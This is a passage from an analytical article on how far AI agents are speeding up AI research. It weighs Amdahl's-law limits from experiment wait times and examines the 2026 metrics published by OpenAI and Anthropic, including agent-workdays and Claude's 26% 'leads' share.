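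Waiting would lower the estimate a lot. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to improve less than performance on human tasks, because labour is only part of research. If the fourfold gain applied only to the three hours of labour in the ten-hour cycle, the whole cycle would be 1.29 times as fast, a gain of 1.6% per point. If the seven hours of waiting never changed, a laboratory could gain 15% per point for fewer than three points before it reached the limit set by Amdahl's law, 1.43 times the original speed. Self-sustaining acceleration through faster labour alone would need research with very little waiting, or agents that keep finding ways to reduce it.

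Fast feedback could also concentrate the gains in one part of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking a result takes few resources, as in speeding up inference, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They show that if a system has two necessary parts whose compute requirements add up, improving only one of them produces a spurt of progress that then stalls. The same mathematics applies to waiting. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, reflecting the common observation that agents contribute to frontier research but only take the low-hanging fruit.

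None of this settles the dispute. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But because experiments involve waiting, we can't safely assume that research speeds up in proportion to task horizons. Doubling the horizon could shorten an experiment cycle very little if the agent only saves labour, or by a large factor if it learns to do without the long experimental run.

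Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish how much they spend on experimental compute in each area of research. They would also like someone to run an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Interviewers could isolate the effect of serial time by also asking how much more progress managers would make if every run finished in half the time but used the same number of GPU-hours.

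### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Both companies published figures on their own research in September 2026, but they measured different things. OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like METR's horizon, this definition measures task length by the time a human would need. It sets no success rate and allows human direction, so an agent that needs help can still qualify.

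OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions in which researchers gave tasks to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. An intervention can delay a project for much longer than it takes to make. If an agent stops at 7 p.m. with a question that takes five minutes to answer, and the researcher reads it at 9 a.m., the project is delayed by 14 hours.

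A time horizon fitted to these results, which give success rates by human time, would not be comparable with METR's. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and can rescue an agent that is going wrong, and the analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It gets this figure by adding up agents' running time and dividing by eight hours. If running time includes waiting, an agent that sits through a seven-hour training run adds almost a full workday while doing very little. The figure also counts an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

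The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of research speed. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This increase in throughput could come from running more experiments in parallel or running smaller ones, without any experiment finishing sooner. OpenAI links the increase to the use of coding agents but adds that its available compute has also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of it.

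Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this rating uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

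*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude helped grade its own contribution. The ratings also don't measure speed. If Claude takes over the launch and supervision of a week-long run, the index can rise while the run still takes a week.

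Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), its August 2026 risk report describes internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but Anthropic does not yet believe that AI has doubled its pace. Such estimates are partly judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys about AI's effect on their work. The review also criticises that earlier report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

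The table shows how each figure would respond if every training run suddenly took twice as long and nothing else changed.

| Figure | What it counts | Effect of runs that take twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Human time for tasks that agents can do | Tasks that include runs would seem longer |
| OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays | Agents' running time | Higher, if waiting counts |
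| OpenAI's experiments per experimenter | Number of experiments | Lower, unless OpenAI added GPUs |
| Anthropic's 26% | Share of work that Claude leads | None |
| Anthropic's estimate of pace | Research speed compared with no AI | Smaller speed-up |

Some of these figures could therefore improve while research slowed down. The last figure comes closest to measuring how much sooner results arrive, but it is the least precise.

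The survey answer of fourfold productivity and the estimate of less than a doubling in pace can both be right. By Amdahl's law, making labour four times as fast makes research less than twice as fast if that labour took up less than two thirds of the original time. The remaining third or more could be compute wait, but it could equally be code review, meetings or decisions that Claude does not speed up. Anthropic could find out which by recording, for a sample of experiments, when somebody proposed each one, when its run started and ended, and when somebody acted on the result.
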